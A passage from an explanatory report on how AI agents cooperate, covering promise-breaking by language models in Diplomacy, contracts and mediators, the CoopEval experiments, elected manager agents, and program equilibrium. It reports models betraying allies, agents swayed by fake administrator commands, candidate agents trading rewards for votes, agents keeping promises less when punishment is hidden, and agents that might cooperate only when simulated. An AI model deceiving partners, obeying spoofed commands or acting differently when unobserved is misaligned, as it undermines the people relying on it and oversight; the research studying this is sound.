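| Mistral-Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

All four models mostly kept their promises to stay neutral and mostly broke their promises to attack together or support a unit. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but must give exactly the right order to keep a promise of support. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the models had particular difficulty with support orders. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some apparent betrayals were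 probably mistakes.

Mistakes are a less convincing explanation for the differences in the first two columns, where Kimi-K2 broke its promises almost three times as often as Gemini. Kimi-K2 also made more promises to attack, but this explains only part of the gap. With the same mix of promises, Gemini would have broken about 40% of them, still well below Kimi-K2's 51%.

The rates are somewhat uncertain because, in a check on 50 messages, judges agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance. The rates also can't be compared with the 0.76% for Cicero, because Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments as a share of all messages, including those that promised nothing. Nor do they show whether the models waited for a decisive moment late in the game, as DeepMind's deviator did. To distinguish a planned betrayal from a mistake or a change of mind,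 researchers need a record of what the agent intended. Shi and colleagues had such a record in their simpler games, where the agents' private plans showed that they had planned most of their broken promises in advance.

Breaking promises doesn't seem to have determined how well the models played. In the tests by Duffy and colleagues, Kimi-K2 broke far more promises than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their scores of 40.6 and 39.5 were well within the margin of error. Both played against weak opponents that may not have punished betrayal effectively. *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), Every's report for general readers, concluded instead that the most successful models had learned to lie and betray.

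Keeping on good terms with other players may even have held back OpenAI's o3. It stayed popular with its opponents while building a large army, but it scored about the same as Kimi-K2. When the researchers removed all communication, o3 did clearly better than Kimi-K2. They suspect that o3 had been reluctant to take territory from its allies, though the game rewards only the winner. As most models gained territory, they also rated other players as less friendly, so an alliance may weaken simply because one member is doing well.

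An agent can also be persuaded to abandon its allies. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which six copies of Mistral-Small all regarded Turkey as an enemy, then had another model, playing Turkey, try to win them over. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy rarely worked. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and messages posing as commands from the game's administrator succeeded 31% of the time. The fake commands also changed the recipients' attitudes much more. A joint plan among agents like these could therefore fail even if none of them had a reason to betray the others. The researchers tested only this small model as a target, and others may be harder to fool.

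A more recent test shows how scoring can prevent rivals from reaching an agreement in the first place. In *Age of LLM* (2026), two language models fight a war in which neither can see the whole map. They can agree to a peace that ends the game at once, so neither can betray the other afterwards. Yet they accepted only one of 14 peace proposals and three of 46 ceasefire proposals.

The low value of peace can explain why players refused it, but distrust can't, because both sides were guaranteed to keep the agreement. A win was worth 3 points and peace gave each player 1. If a loss was worth nothing, a player should have refused peace whenever it thought its chance of winning was better than one in three. In an evenly matched game, fighting on was worth an average of 1.5 points to each side. Unless a draw was likely, at least one player always had a better than one-in-three chance of winning,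 so both could seldom gain by stopping.

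## Binding contracts and mediators

DeepMind's patient deviator kept almost all its agreements because the other players would have punished a betrayal on later turns. With an outside enforcer, agents can rely on an agreement even if they will never meet again. The enforcer can hold them to a contract that changes what they earn from each move, or act as a mediator and make the moves for them.

### A contract between the roasters

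Suppose the roasters' agents sign a contract before placing the joint order. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector pays the cooperator an amount t.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **A defects** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

Suppose a contract makes an agent that defects pay t to one that cooperates. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If B defects, A gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases when t is above 1. Both agents should sign, because they get 2 each under the contract and 1 each without it. If both cooperate, neither pays anything. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses the same game with 3 subtracted from every payoff, and sets t at 1.5.

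Having to pay the victim deters a rival more than having to pay the platform a fine of the same size, because the payment to the victim also raises a competitor's payoff. To deter an agent with rivalry weight β, the payment must exceed (1 + 2β)/(1 + β), which is never more than 1.5. At β = 0.5, the payment must exceed 1.33, while a fine would have to exceed 2.

The platform doesn't have to catch every private purchase. Suppose it makes an agent pay t after a fraction d of defections and, by mistake, after a fraction f of honest months. Defecting adds (d − f)t to an agent's expected payments, so the contract deters an agent with no rivalry when (d − f)t is above 1. A monitor that catches 70% of private purchases and wrongly flags 10% of honest months was slightly too unreliable to support tit-for-tat at δ = 0.8, but it can support a contract with a payment of 1.7. This is possible because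 the parties to a contract can raise the payment, while an agent that retaliates can only withhold its future cooperation. The payment can't exceed what each agent can afford, and the platform may need to hold the money as a deposit.

### A mediator for the roasters

A mediator can get the same result without payments. It publishes a rule, and each agent then decides whether to delegate its move. Under the rule for the roasters, the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that agent.

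| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

A never does worse by delegating than by choosing its own move. Delegating earns A more than cooperating whatever B does. It earns the same as defecting if B chooses its own move, and more than defecting if B delegates too (2 instead of 1).

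Rivalry doesn't weaken this arrangement as long as β is below 1. An agent that refuses to delegate can't exploit a partner that has delegated, because the mediator responds by defecting. The best the agent can get is mutual defection, which it values less than mutual cooperation at any β below 1.

However, mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If B is certain to defect without delegating, A gets 1 whether it delegates or not. A has a reason to delegate only if it thinks B might delegate too.

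Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable party that acts on behalf of agents that ask it to, in a way fixed in advance, but can't force anyone to use it. They show that in many kinds of game, mediators allow for plans that no coalition would want to abandon. Agents that can read one another's code may be able to make similar conditional commitments without a mediator.

To enforce the roasters' contract, the platform must find out what each agent did and be able to transfer money between them. A mediator only needs to know which agents delegated, but it must fully control their moves. If A's agent could delegate its order and then buy privately through a second account, it would get 3 and leave B with 0.

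Payments can also persuade agents to follow some plans that they would refuse from a mediator. Christoffersen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents in Cleanup, a game where agents earn rewards by eating apples that grow only if someone cleans a polluted river. Cleaning earns nothing, so no agent would agree to clean while the others ate, but an agent will clean if the others pay it for each square of river it cleans. With a training method designed for contracts, the agents did about as well as, or better than, a single controller running all of them.

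### When promises to pay are one-sided

The roasters' contract takes effect only if both agents sign it. If each agent instead makes its own binding promise to pay the other, they may fail to cooperate.

*Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim gets nothing. If one player promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating, the other cooperates and ends up with 2, but the player who made the promise still defects and ends up with 3. If the second player makes the same promise in return, both cooperate and get 4 each. In another game, successive one-sided offers never lead the players to the best joint outcome.

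Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, explain why such offers can fail even when they cost nothing to make, everyone knows the payoffs and a court enforces every promise. Each player makes the offer that is best for itself, which may not be the best offer for both players.

In one example, two agents each decide whether to contribute to a shared project. If both contribute, each gets 2. If only one does, it loses 1 and the other gets 4. If neither contributes, both get nothing. Suppose each promises to pay the other 2.1 for contributing. Both then contribute, the payments cancel out, and each gets 2.

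A can do better by changing its promise. It still offers 2.1 if both contribute, but only 1.1 if B contributes alone. The table gives A's payoff first, after all payments.

| Who contributes | Original promises | After A changes its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only B | 1.9, 1.1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Only A | 1.1, 1.9 | 1.1, 1.9 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A now prefers not to contribute, because it gets 2.9 instead of 2 when B contributes. B still contributes, because 0.1 is better than nothing. The change raises A's payoff by 0.9, cuts B's by 1.9 and reduces the total from 4 to 3. B could have changed its own promise in the same way, so the original promises are not stable.

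This move tempts A because greed exceeds fear in the example, by 2 to 1. In the roasters' game they are equal, and paying B 1.1 to cooperate alone would leave A with 1.9 instead of 2. Jackson and Wilkie found that the result depends on the game. One-sided offers lead to efficient outcomes in some versions of the tragedy of the commons, but not in voluntary contribution games like this one. They can even make every equilibrium inefficient in a game that has an efficient one without them.

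Later researchers have changed how agents make the promises. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), players in effect submit their offers to a mediator, which can close the negotiations and enforce the payments.

### Who gets the gains

Christoffersen and colleagues study a procedure in which one agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. They prove that if the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest possible total payoff. That total can still be divided very unequally, even though every agent must accept the contract.

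The total is highest because the proposer can keep nearly all the gains and so does best by making the total as large as possible. The others will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than refusing. Suppose A adds a 0.99 signing fee, paid by B to A, to the roasters' contract. B ends up with 1.01, just above the 1 it would get by refusing, and A gets 2.99.

Rivalry limits how unequal the contract can be, because the fee B pays also raises A's payoff. B will pay at most (1 − β)/(1 + β), which is 1 at β = 0 and 0.33 at β = 0.5. This makes a rivalrous agent harder to exploit in a negotiation, but it may also reject a contract that would benefit it.

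### Testing the mechanisms side by side

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts and mediators with repeated play and reputation, using the same language models and games. They also proved that whenever a game has an outcome that every player strictly prefers to a Nash equilibrium, each mechanism can support that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation need a high enough δ for this, and reputation also needs full records.

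In the roasters' game, the equilibrium with a mediator has both agents propose the mediator described above, vote only for that design, and delegate if it wins. If another design wins, they defect. The proof for contracts is similar, except that each agent that cooperates collects a payment from every other agent, larger than anything an agent could gain by defecting. Like the folk theorem, the result shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee it, because rejecting every contract and defecting is also an equilibrium.

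The researchers tested four social dilemmas.

| Game | Choice | Each gets if all cooperate | Each gets if all defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | the roasters' game | 2 | 1 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | two agents each name a number from 2 to 5; if they differ, the lower bidder gets the lower number plus 2 and the other gets it minus 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Trust game | one agent decides whether to invest more with a partner, which decides whether to share the returns | 10 | 4 |
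| Public goods | three agents each keep 1 point or put it in a pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and divide equally | 1.5 | 1 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, each agent does best by naming a number just below the other's. If both reason this way, they end up with 2 each, although they could have had 5.

Six models played in every combination: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts hid the names of the games and told each agent to maximise its own points. The researchers ran each combination three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions in total.

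The agents had to design the contracts and mediators themselves:

1. Each agent proposed a contract or a mediator. A contract set one number for each move, which an agent making that move would receive from the others or pay to them. A mediator's rule set one move for each possible number of delegating agents.
2. The agents voted for as many of the proposals as they liked. The one with the most votes won, and the experimenters broke ties at random.
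3. If the winner was a contract, each agent decided whether to sign it. It took effect only if all of them did.
4. The agents played the game once. If there was a mediator, they could delegate to it or choose their own move.

With repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, each agent met a new partner every round. One version showed each agent its partner's recent games, and a fuller version also showed the recent games of that partner's earlier partners.

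### What the agents achieved

The table puts all four games on a common scale, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The scores for individual games are converted from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
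| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated with any regularity. The newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. The instruction to maximise their own points probably contributed to this, but the models received the same instruction in the tests where they cooperated.

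Contracts had the highest mean mainly because of the public goods game. In the roasters' game, contracts and mediation did about equally well, and repetition did only a little worse. Repetition did best in the trust game.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, where the best joint outcome appears to give each agent a payoff of 5. Agents averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen gained little or nothing from contracts in this game. A contract removes the reward for cheating, but the obstacle to cooperation in a stag hunt is distrust, which a record of past cooperation may reduce more easily.

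Some agents also wrote poor rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the partner did. In the trust game, only 50% to 67% of proposals from models other than Claude did what their designers needed. One example mediator in the study's prompts would make the same move whether one agent delegated or both did. Delegating to it is no different from making that move oneself, so it can't solve the dilemma.

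Even when the winning mediator was sound, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still picked its move at random to remain unpredictable. Contracts were easier for the weaker models because the best move was usually obvious once all the agents had signed.

Contracts divided the gains unequally in practice too. In the public goods game, Qwen averaged 1.78 points with contracts, more than the 1.5 it would have got if everyone had contributed. Claude averaged 0.85, less than it would have got if nobody had contributed. Claude's average is very uncertain because it comes from only three runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

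### What happens when successful models spread

Owners are likely to choose agents that earn more. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of each model that scored above average.

| Mechanism | Score with equal shares | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
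| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

They couldn't do the same for reputation, because agents there face changing partners and pairings have no fixed score.

Scores changed during the simulation because the mix of models changed, not because any model learned. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o lost points whenever it cooperated with a defector, so it disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation disappeared with it. With a mediator, GPT-4o instead did badly because the mediator defected against it when it failed to delegate. Models that delegated did better and spread, until nearly every agent was playing with others that delegated.

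A model's early success could also depend on partners that later disappeared. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen earned the second-highest score at the start and the second-lowest at the end.

Selection for payoff can therefore favour cooperation when the rules reward it. But the simulation included only six existing models, none of them trained to exploit the mechanisms. A new agent better at writing one-sided contracts might spread at the others' expense.

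### Why more history hurt

According to the theory of standing, agents need to know whether a partner's past defections were justified. The fuller record gave agents some of this information, but they cooperated less with it. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the fuller record was harder to use. A contract states how much an agent will gain or lose from each move. With a reputation system, an agent has to interpret a history, predict what its partner will do and work out how future partners will judge its response.

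The agents' written reasoning supports this explanation. They mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of decisions under the reputation mechanism, far more often than under the other mechanisms. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet.

Longer records had a less consistent effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with the fuller record averaged 1.54 points when they saw two past rounds, 1.36 when they saw three and 1.41 when they saw four. Payoffs showed no similar decline when agents played the same partner repeatedly. With the simpler record, average payoffs fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as δ rose from 0.7 to 0.9, even though a higher δ means a longer game, which should make a good reputation more valuable.

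The experiment tested standing only partially, because an agent needs its partner's complete history to work out the partner's standing, and these agents saw only a few rounds. They also had no way to agree on what counted as a justified defection, whereas the agents with contracts and mediators could vote on a rule. Tewolde cautions that the study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and that other versions could change the ranking.

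### What the comparison leaves out

The games had only two or three players, and the experimenters' software tracked every move and transferred payments perfectly. Real agents may have no form of payment that the other side values equally. Developers have since released newer models than the six in the study.

The experiment also did not test rivals, because its agents aimed to maximise their own points and their reasoning almost never mentioned wanting to beat the other player. A contract with a payment of 1.2 would be enough for two such agents in the roasters' game, but deterring an agent with β = 0.5 would take a payment above 1.33. The mediator should work better with rivals, since delegating to it is worthwhile at any β below 1.

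Contracts and mediators can also strengthen a cartel. In the Cournot game that Yao and colleagues studied, a seller can gain about 3.5 by breaking an agreement to restrict supply. If a contract makes a seller who cheats alone pay its partner 4, the sellers can keep prices high even if they meet only once. A platform that enforces contracts automatically would enforce this one too, unless its operator checks for harm to outsiders. Tewolde argues that people testing these mechanisms should ask who benefits and who loses.

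### Who enforces the agreement

In CoopEval the enforcer had no stake in the game. Suppose instead that roaster A runs the platform and can declare that its own agent cooperated even when it defected. A then defects whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 3 and B gets 0. If B defects, both would normally get 1, but A falsely claims to be the victim and collects the payment of 1.5, leaving B with −0.5. B's best option under the contract is therefore to cooperate and get 0. Without a contract it would get 1, so it should refuse to sign.

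An independent platform can be dishonest too. An agent that would gain 1 by cheating unpunished can offer the platform a bribe of almost 1 to overlook it. The platform will refuse only if it expects to lose more than the bribe, for example in future fees from customers who hear about it. A deposit guarantees that an agent can pay a penalty, but the platform may still judge the agent unfairly.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that govern one another. Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds, with the same 20 tokens a round and multiplier of 1.6 as in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. In most versions, one agent was also the manager. It alone saw what each agent had contributed, and it could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishments and another 10 on rewards. Each token it spent took three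 from the punished agent or gave three to the rewarded one. In versions where the agents elected their manager, they voted every five rounds, after speeches and private messages.

A worker gains 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. The manager must spend 5 tokens to outweigh that gain, so it can deter only two complete free-riders in a round. It has some incentive to, because each worker that returns to contributing fully adds 6.4 tokens a round to the manager's own payoff.

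The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus in June 2026. They counted any contribution above zero as cooperation.

Seyedin and colleagues credit managers with raising cooperation among Grok agents from 16% to 100%, but communication probably explains most of the change. The agents that cooperated 16% of the time had no manager and couldn't talk. When Grok agents could talk but had no manager, they cooperated 95% of the time. Similarly, Qwen agents cooperated 62% of the time with communication alone, and between 56% and 76% with various kinds of manager.

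Mixtures of different models provide better evidence that managers helped, because their members could talk whether or not they had a manager. All six mixtures cooperated at least 99% of the time with an elected manager. Without one, the five mixtures that included Qwen cooperated between 80.5% and 90% of the time, while the mixture without Qwen still cooperated 99.5% of the time.

### When enforcers want to keep their jobs

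A salary of 5 tokens a round, or 25 over a five-round term, made being manager more attractive. A candidate could promise rewards in return for votes and still profit. The table shows how many such offers the agents made in private messages per 100 agent-rounds (an agent-round is one agent playing one round).

| Model | No salary | Salary of 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
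| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Three models that had made no offers began making them once the job paid. Of the deals the researchers could follow to the end, the agents honoured only 18%. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. The manager could punish agents for not contributing, but no one enforced the private deals.

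At least one offer that the researchers counted as a deal was not corrupt. In it, Claude asked for the recipient's vote and promised to reward agents that cooperated, which a manager is supposed to do. Groups managed by Claude also had the highest total earnings, although their workers ran on Claude too and already contributed reliably.

A separate experiment varied who could see the manager's punishments. When everyone could see them, agents running on Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a promise to contribute. When even the targets weren't told who had punished them, they broke 2.0% to 4.3% of their promises. Qwen broke about 21% of its promises either way. The increases are small, and Seyedin and colleagues don't estimate how much the results varied by chance over five trials, but they are consistent with agents being more honest when enforcement is public.

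Elections rarely removed a manager. The incumbent won all 27 elections in groups running on a single model and 44 of 48 in mixed groups, partly because opponents split their votes among several challengers. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that elections do not correct bad leadership, but the results don't establish this. The mixed groups were already cooperating almost all the time, so voters had little reason to replace the manager. In the single-model groups, every challenger ran on the same model as the incumbent, so would probably have managed much the same way.

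## Agents that can read or predict one another

An enforcer can be biased, open to bribes or hard to vote out. Software agents may not need one, because their owners can show each other the code that will make the decision. Each agent can then check the other's code and cooperate only if it finds that the other will too. Even when the code is secret, an agent may be able to predict what a similar partner will do.

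### Programs that cooperate with their copies

Suppose each roaster submits a program to handle the joint order. Each program reads the other's code, then cooperates or defects. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium between such programs, in which neither owner can do better by submitting a different one. His example was a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

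If B submits this program, A gets 2 by submitting a copy and at most 1 by submitting anything else, because B's program then defects. Two copies therefore cooperate even if they will never meet again, without payments or a third party. As with the mediator, this works for any rivalry weight β below 1.

However, the two texts must match exactly. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld points out that one extra space is enough to make two such programs defect. They would also defect if one said "if the programs match, cooperate; otherwise defect" and the other said "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Owners can agree on a text beforehand, but owners who write complicated programs separately will not produce identical ones by accident. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare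 a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. An owner could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to judge each one in advance.

Matching programs can also enforce an unequal deal. In one of Oesterheld's examples, one player's program cooperates 60% of the time and the other's always cooperates, but each defects unless the other player submits the agreed program. In the roasters' game, the first player averages 2.4 and the second 1.2, which is more than the second would get from mutual defection. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the owners have to settle on one of many equilibria, as they do in repeated play.

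### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could cooperate without being identical. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its rules of proof are sound, because it never cooperates with a program that will defect.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it. It seems that they might search for ever, or give up and defect. In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The argument has four steps:

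1. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate.
2. So if the statement "both cooperate" has a proof, it is true. This follows from the two programs' code, so it can itself be proved.
3. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement.
4. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists. Each program finds it and cooperates.

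The third step is the surprising one. By Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove, though one might expect it to be able to do so for every statement.

FairBots can cooperate even if their owners write them in different programming languages or give them somewhat different rules of proof. Barasz and colleagues add that two FairBots still cooperate if each checks only the proofs up to a certain length, as long as that limit is high enough.

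FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it exploits a program that always cooperates, because that program fails the second test. Other rivals that can read such a program can exploit it too.

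Small changes to a proof-based program can reverse what it does. For example, a program might cooperate unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. They do so because the four steps work equally well with "defect" in place of "cooperate". In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when this program meets a FairBot with a limit on its search. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns either program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot can't be exploited, so it defects and its partner cooperates. In the roasters' game, FairBot would get 3 and its partner 0.

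Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left this pairing as an open problem in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). They also give other cases in which programs that look hostile cooperate and programs that look friendly do not. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with proof-checking software but could not settle every pairing, because some depend on an unsolved question about how long a proof must be to show that another program's search will fail. Specialists have to prove theorems to find out what two ten-line programs will do, so an ordinary owner can't expect to tell by reading them.

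In practice, most current AI agents run on large neural networks, and Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of such a network.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program that can't prove what its partner will do could run the partner's code to find out. But if A's program runs B's, and B's program begins by running A's, neither ever reaches a decision. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how its partner's program would play against it and copies that choice.

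When two of these programs meet, A's program may run B's, which may run A's again, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain has 1/ε runs on average, or ten at ε = 0.1. The last run cooperates without running the other program, and each earlier run copies the move of the run it started. Both programs therefore always cooperate, and each roaster gets 2.

Suppose A submits a program that always defects. B's program cooperates with probability ε, which gives A 3, and otherwise copies the defection, which gives A 1. A's expected payoff is 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε, which is less than 2 whenever ε is below 1/2. The table shows what other programs earn against Oesterheld's at ε = 0.1.

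| A's program | Chance that B cooperates | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld's program | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Always cooperates | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates half the time | 55% | 1.6 | 1.45 |
| Always defects | 10% | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat. The outright cooperation corresponds to tit-for-tat's cooperative first move, and the simulated move corresponds to the partner's last one. An agent with rivalry weight β does best to cooperate if 1 − ε is at least (1 + 2β)/(2 + β), the same threshold that δ had to reach in the repeated game. At β = 0.5, ε can be no more than 0.2. In both settings, the more a partner's cooperation depends on an agent's own, the more the agent is deterred from cheating.

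A simulating program can cooperate with a partner whose code is worded differently, because it responds to what the partner does rather than how the code looks. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that Oesterheld's simulating program and a proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other, so the two roasters don't need to choose the same method.

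With a third roaster, the simulations multiply because each program has two partners to simulate. Each run now starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. At ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so after ten layers, the next layer alone would average more than 350 runs. Cooper and colleagues compare this growth to a hydra. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton show how to make the simulations end with more than two players. Their programs can also disclose private information when certain conditions are met, which matters when an agent can't predict its partner without knowing, say, the partner's budget.

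### Is the code shown the code that runs?

All of these programs assume that the text an agent reads is the program that will act. If A can show B a FairBot and then run a defector, B's program cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if programs aren't chosen at random, and each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other sees, the only possible outcomes are the equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

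The roasters could have the importer's platform run both programs. The platform would have less to do than under a contract, because it would only need to run the code it received. But the roasters would still depend on a third party, and A could still buy privately through a second account, as with a mediator.

Testing an agent is a less reliable way to predict its behavior than reading its code. As Duclaux and colleagues note, a program can behave differently in every case that others haven't tested. Simulation has a similar weakness in practice. Oesterheld's argument requires the simulated partner to act as it would in the real order, but an agent may notice that no money is moving and cooperate only in the simulation.

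Being read has disadvantages even for an honest agent. Oesterheld notes that trading firms don't publish their trading programs, since a competitor could use the information against them. A roaster's program, for example, might contain the highest price the roaster is willing to pay. Agents that read code only superficially are also easy to fool. In an early tournament Oesterheld describes, many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code as a sign of cooperation, and the winning program contained those words but defected.

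### Reading only part of the code

Owners may be willing to reveal only some information about their agents. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with eight simple programs, including FairBot under another name, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for its victim. Each program received a signal that narrowed down which of the eight it was facing. It cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing a program it would cooperate with under full information.

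The researchers varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent the signal removed, from none to all, and let successful programs spread through simulated populations. When programs required 80% confidence and the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50% confidence, cooperation required signals to remove 14% of the uncertainty if they were based on the opponent's behaviour and 7% if they were based on its code. Programs that required certainty needed to know exactly which program they faced.

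The sharp jump shows that partial disclosure can be enough, but the percentages come from one small set of programs that every player knew in advance. A real rival could write a program outside that set that gives the same signal as a cooperative one. The results also depend partly on an assumption about the pairings that the researchers couldn't settle. Under the opposite assumption, revealing more still eventually led to full cooperation, but not at a single threshold.

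### Language models that read and write programs

Language models can read code without proving anything about it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of one another's strategies, which would make program equilibrium more practical. Whether this works depends on how often the models misread those strategies.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could predict a strategy's behaviour from its code. They used 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read each strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In one version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string so that a model could not recognise a strategy such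 as tit-for-tat by its name.

| Model | Original code | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi-K2, reasoning step by step | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 41.5% |

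The models made more mistakes with strategies that act partly at random.

The roasters' game gives a way to judge whether such accuracy is enough. Let d be the share of defecting programs that the reader recognises and f the share of cooperative ones that it wrongly rejects. If the reader cooperates with every program it accepts, an owner with no rivalry does better by submitting a cooperative program when d − f is above 0.5. A model that is right 84% of the time about both kinds has a difference of 0.68, which is enough. But an owner with β = 0.5 needs a difference of 0.8, which requires 90% accuracy, and none of the models reached that. A rival might also try to mislead the reader, which the people who wrote these 239 strategies weren't trying to do.

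In a second experiment, agents running on Kimi-K2 wrote their own programs. Each program played ten rounds of a game and could read its opponent's code while playing. The agents then saw each other's programs and wrote new ones, ten times in all. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, where a player who takes the other's coins gains less than the other loses.

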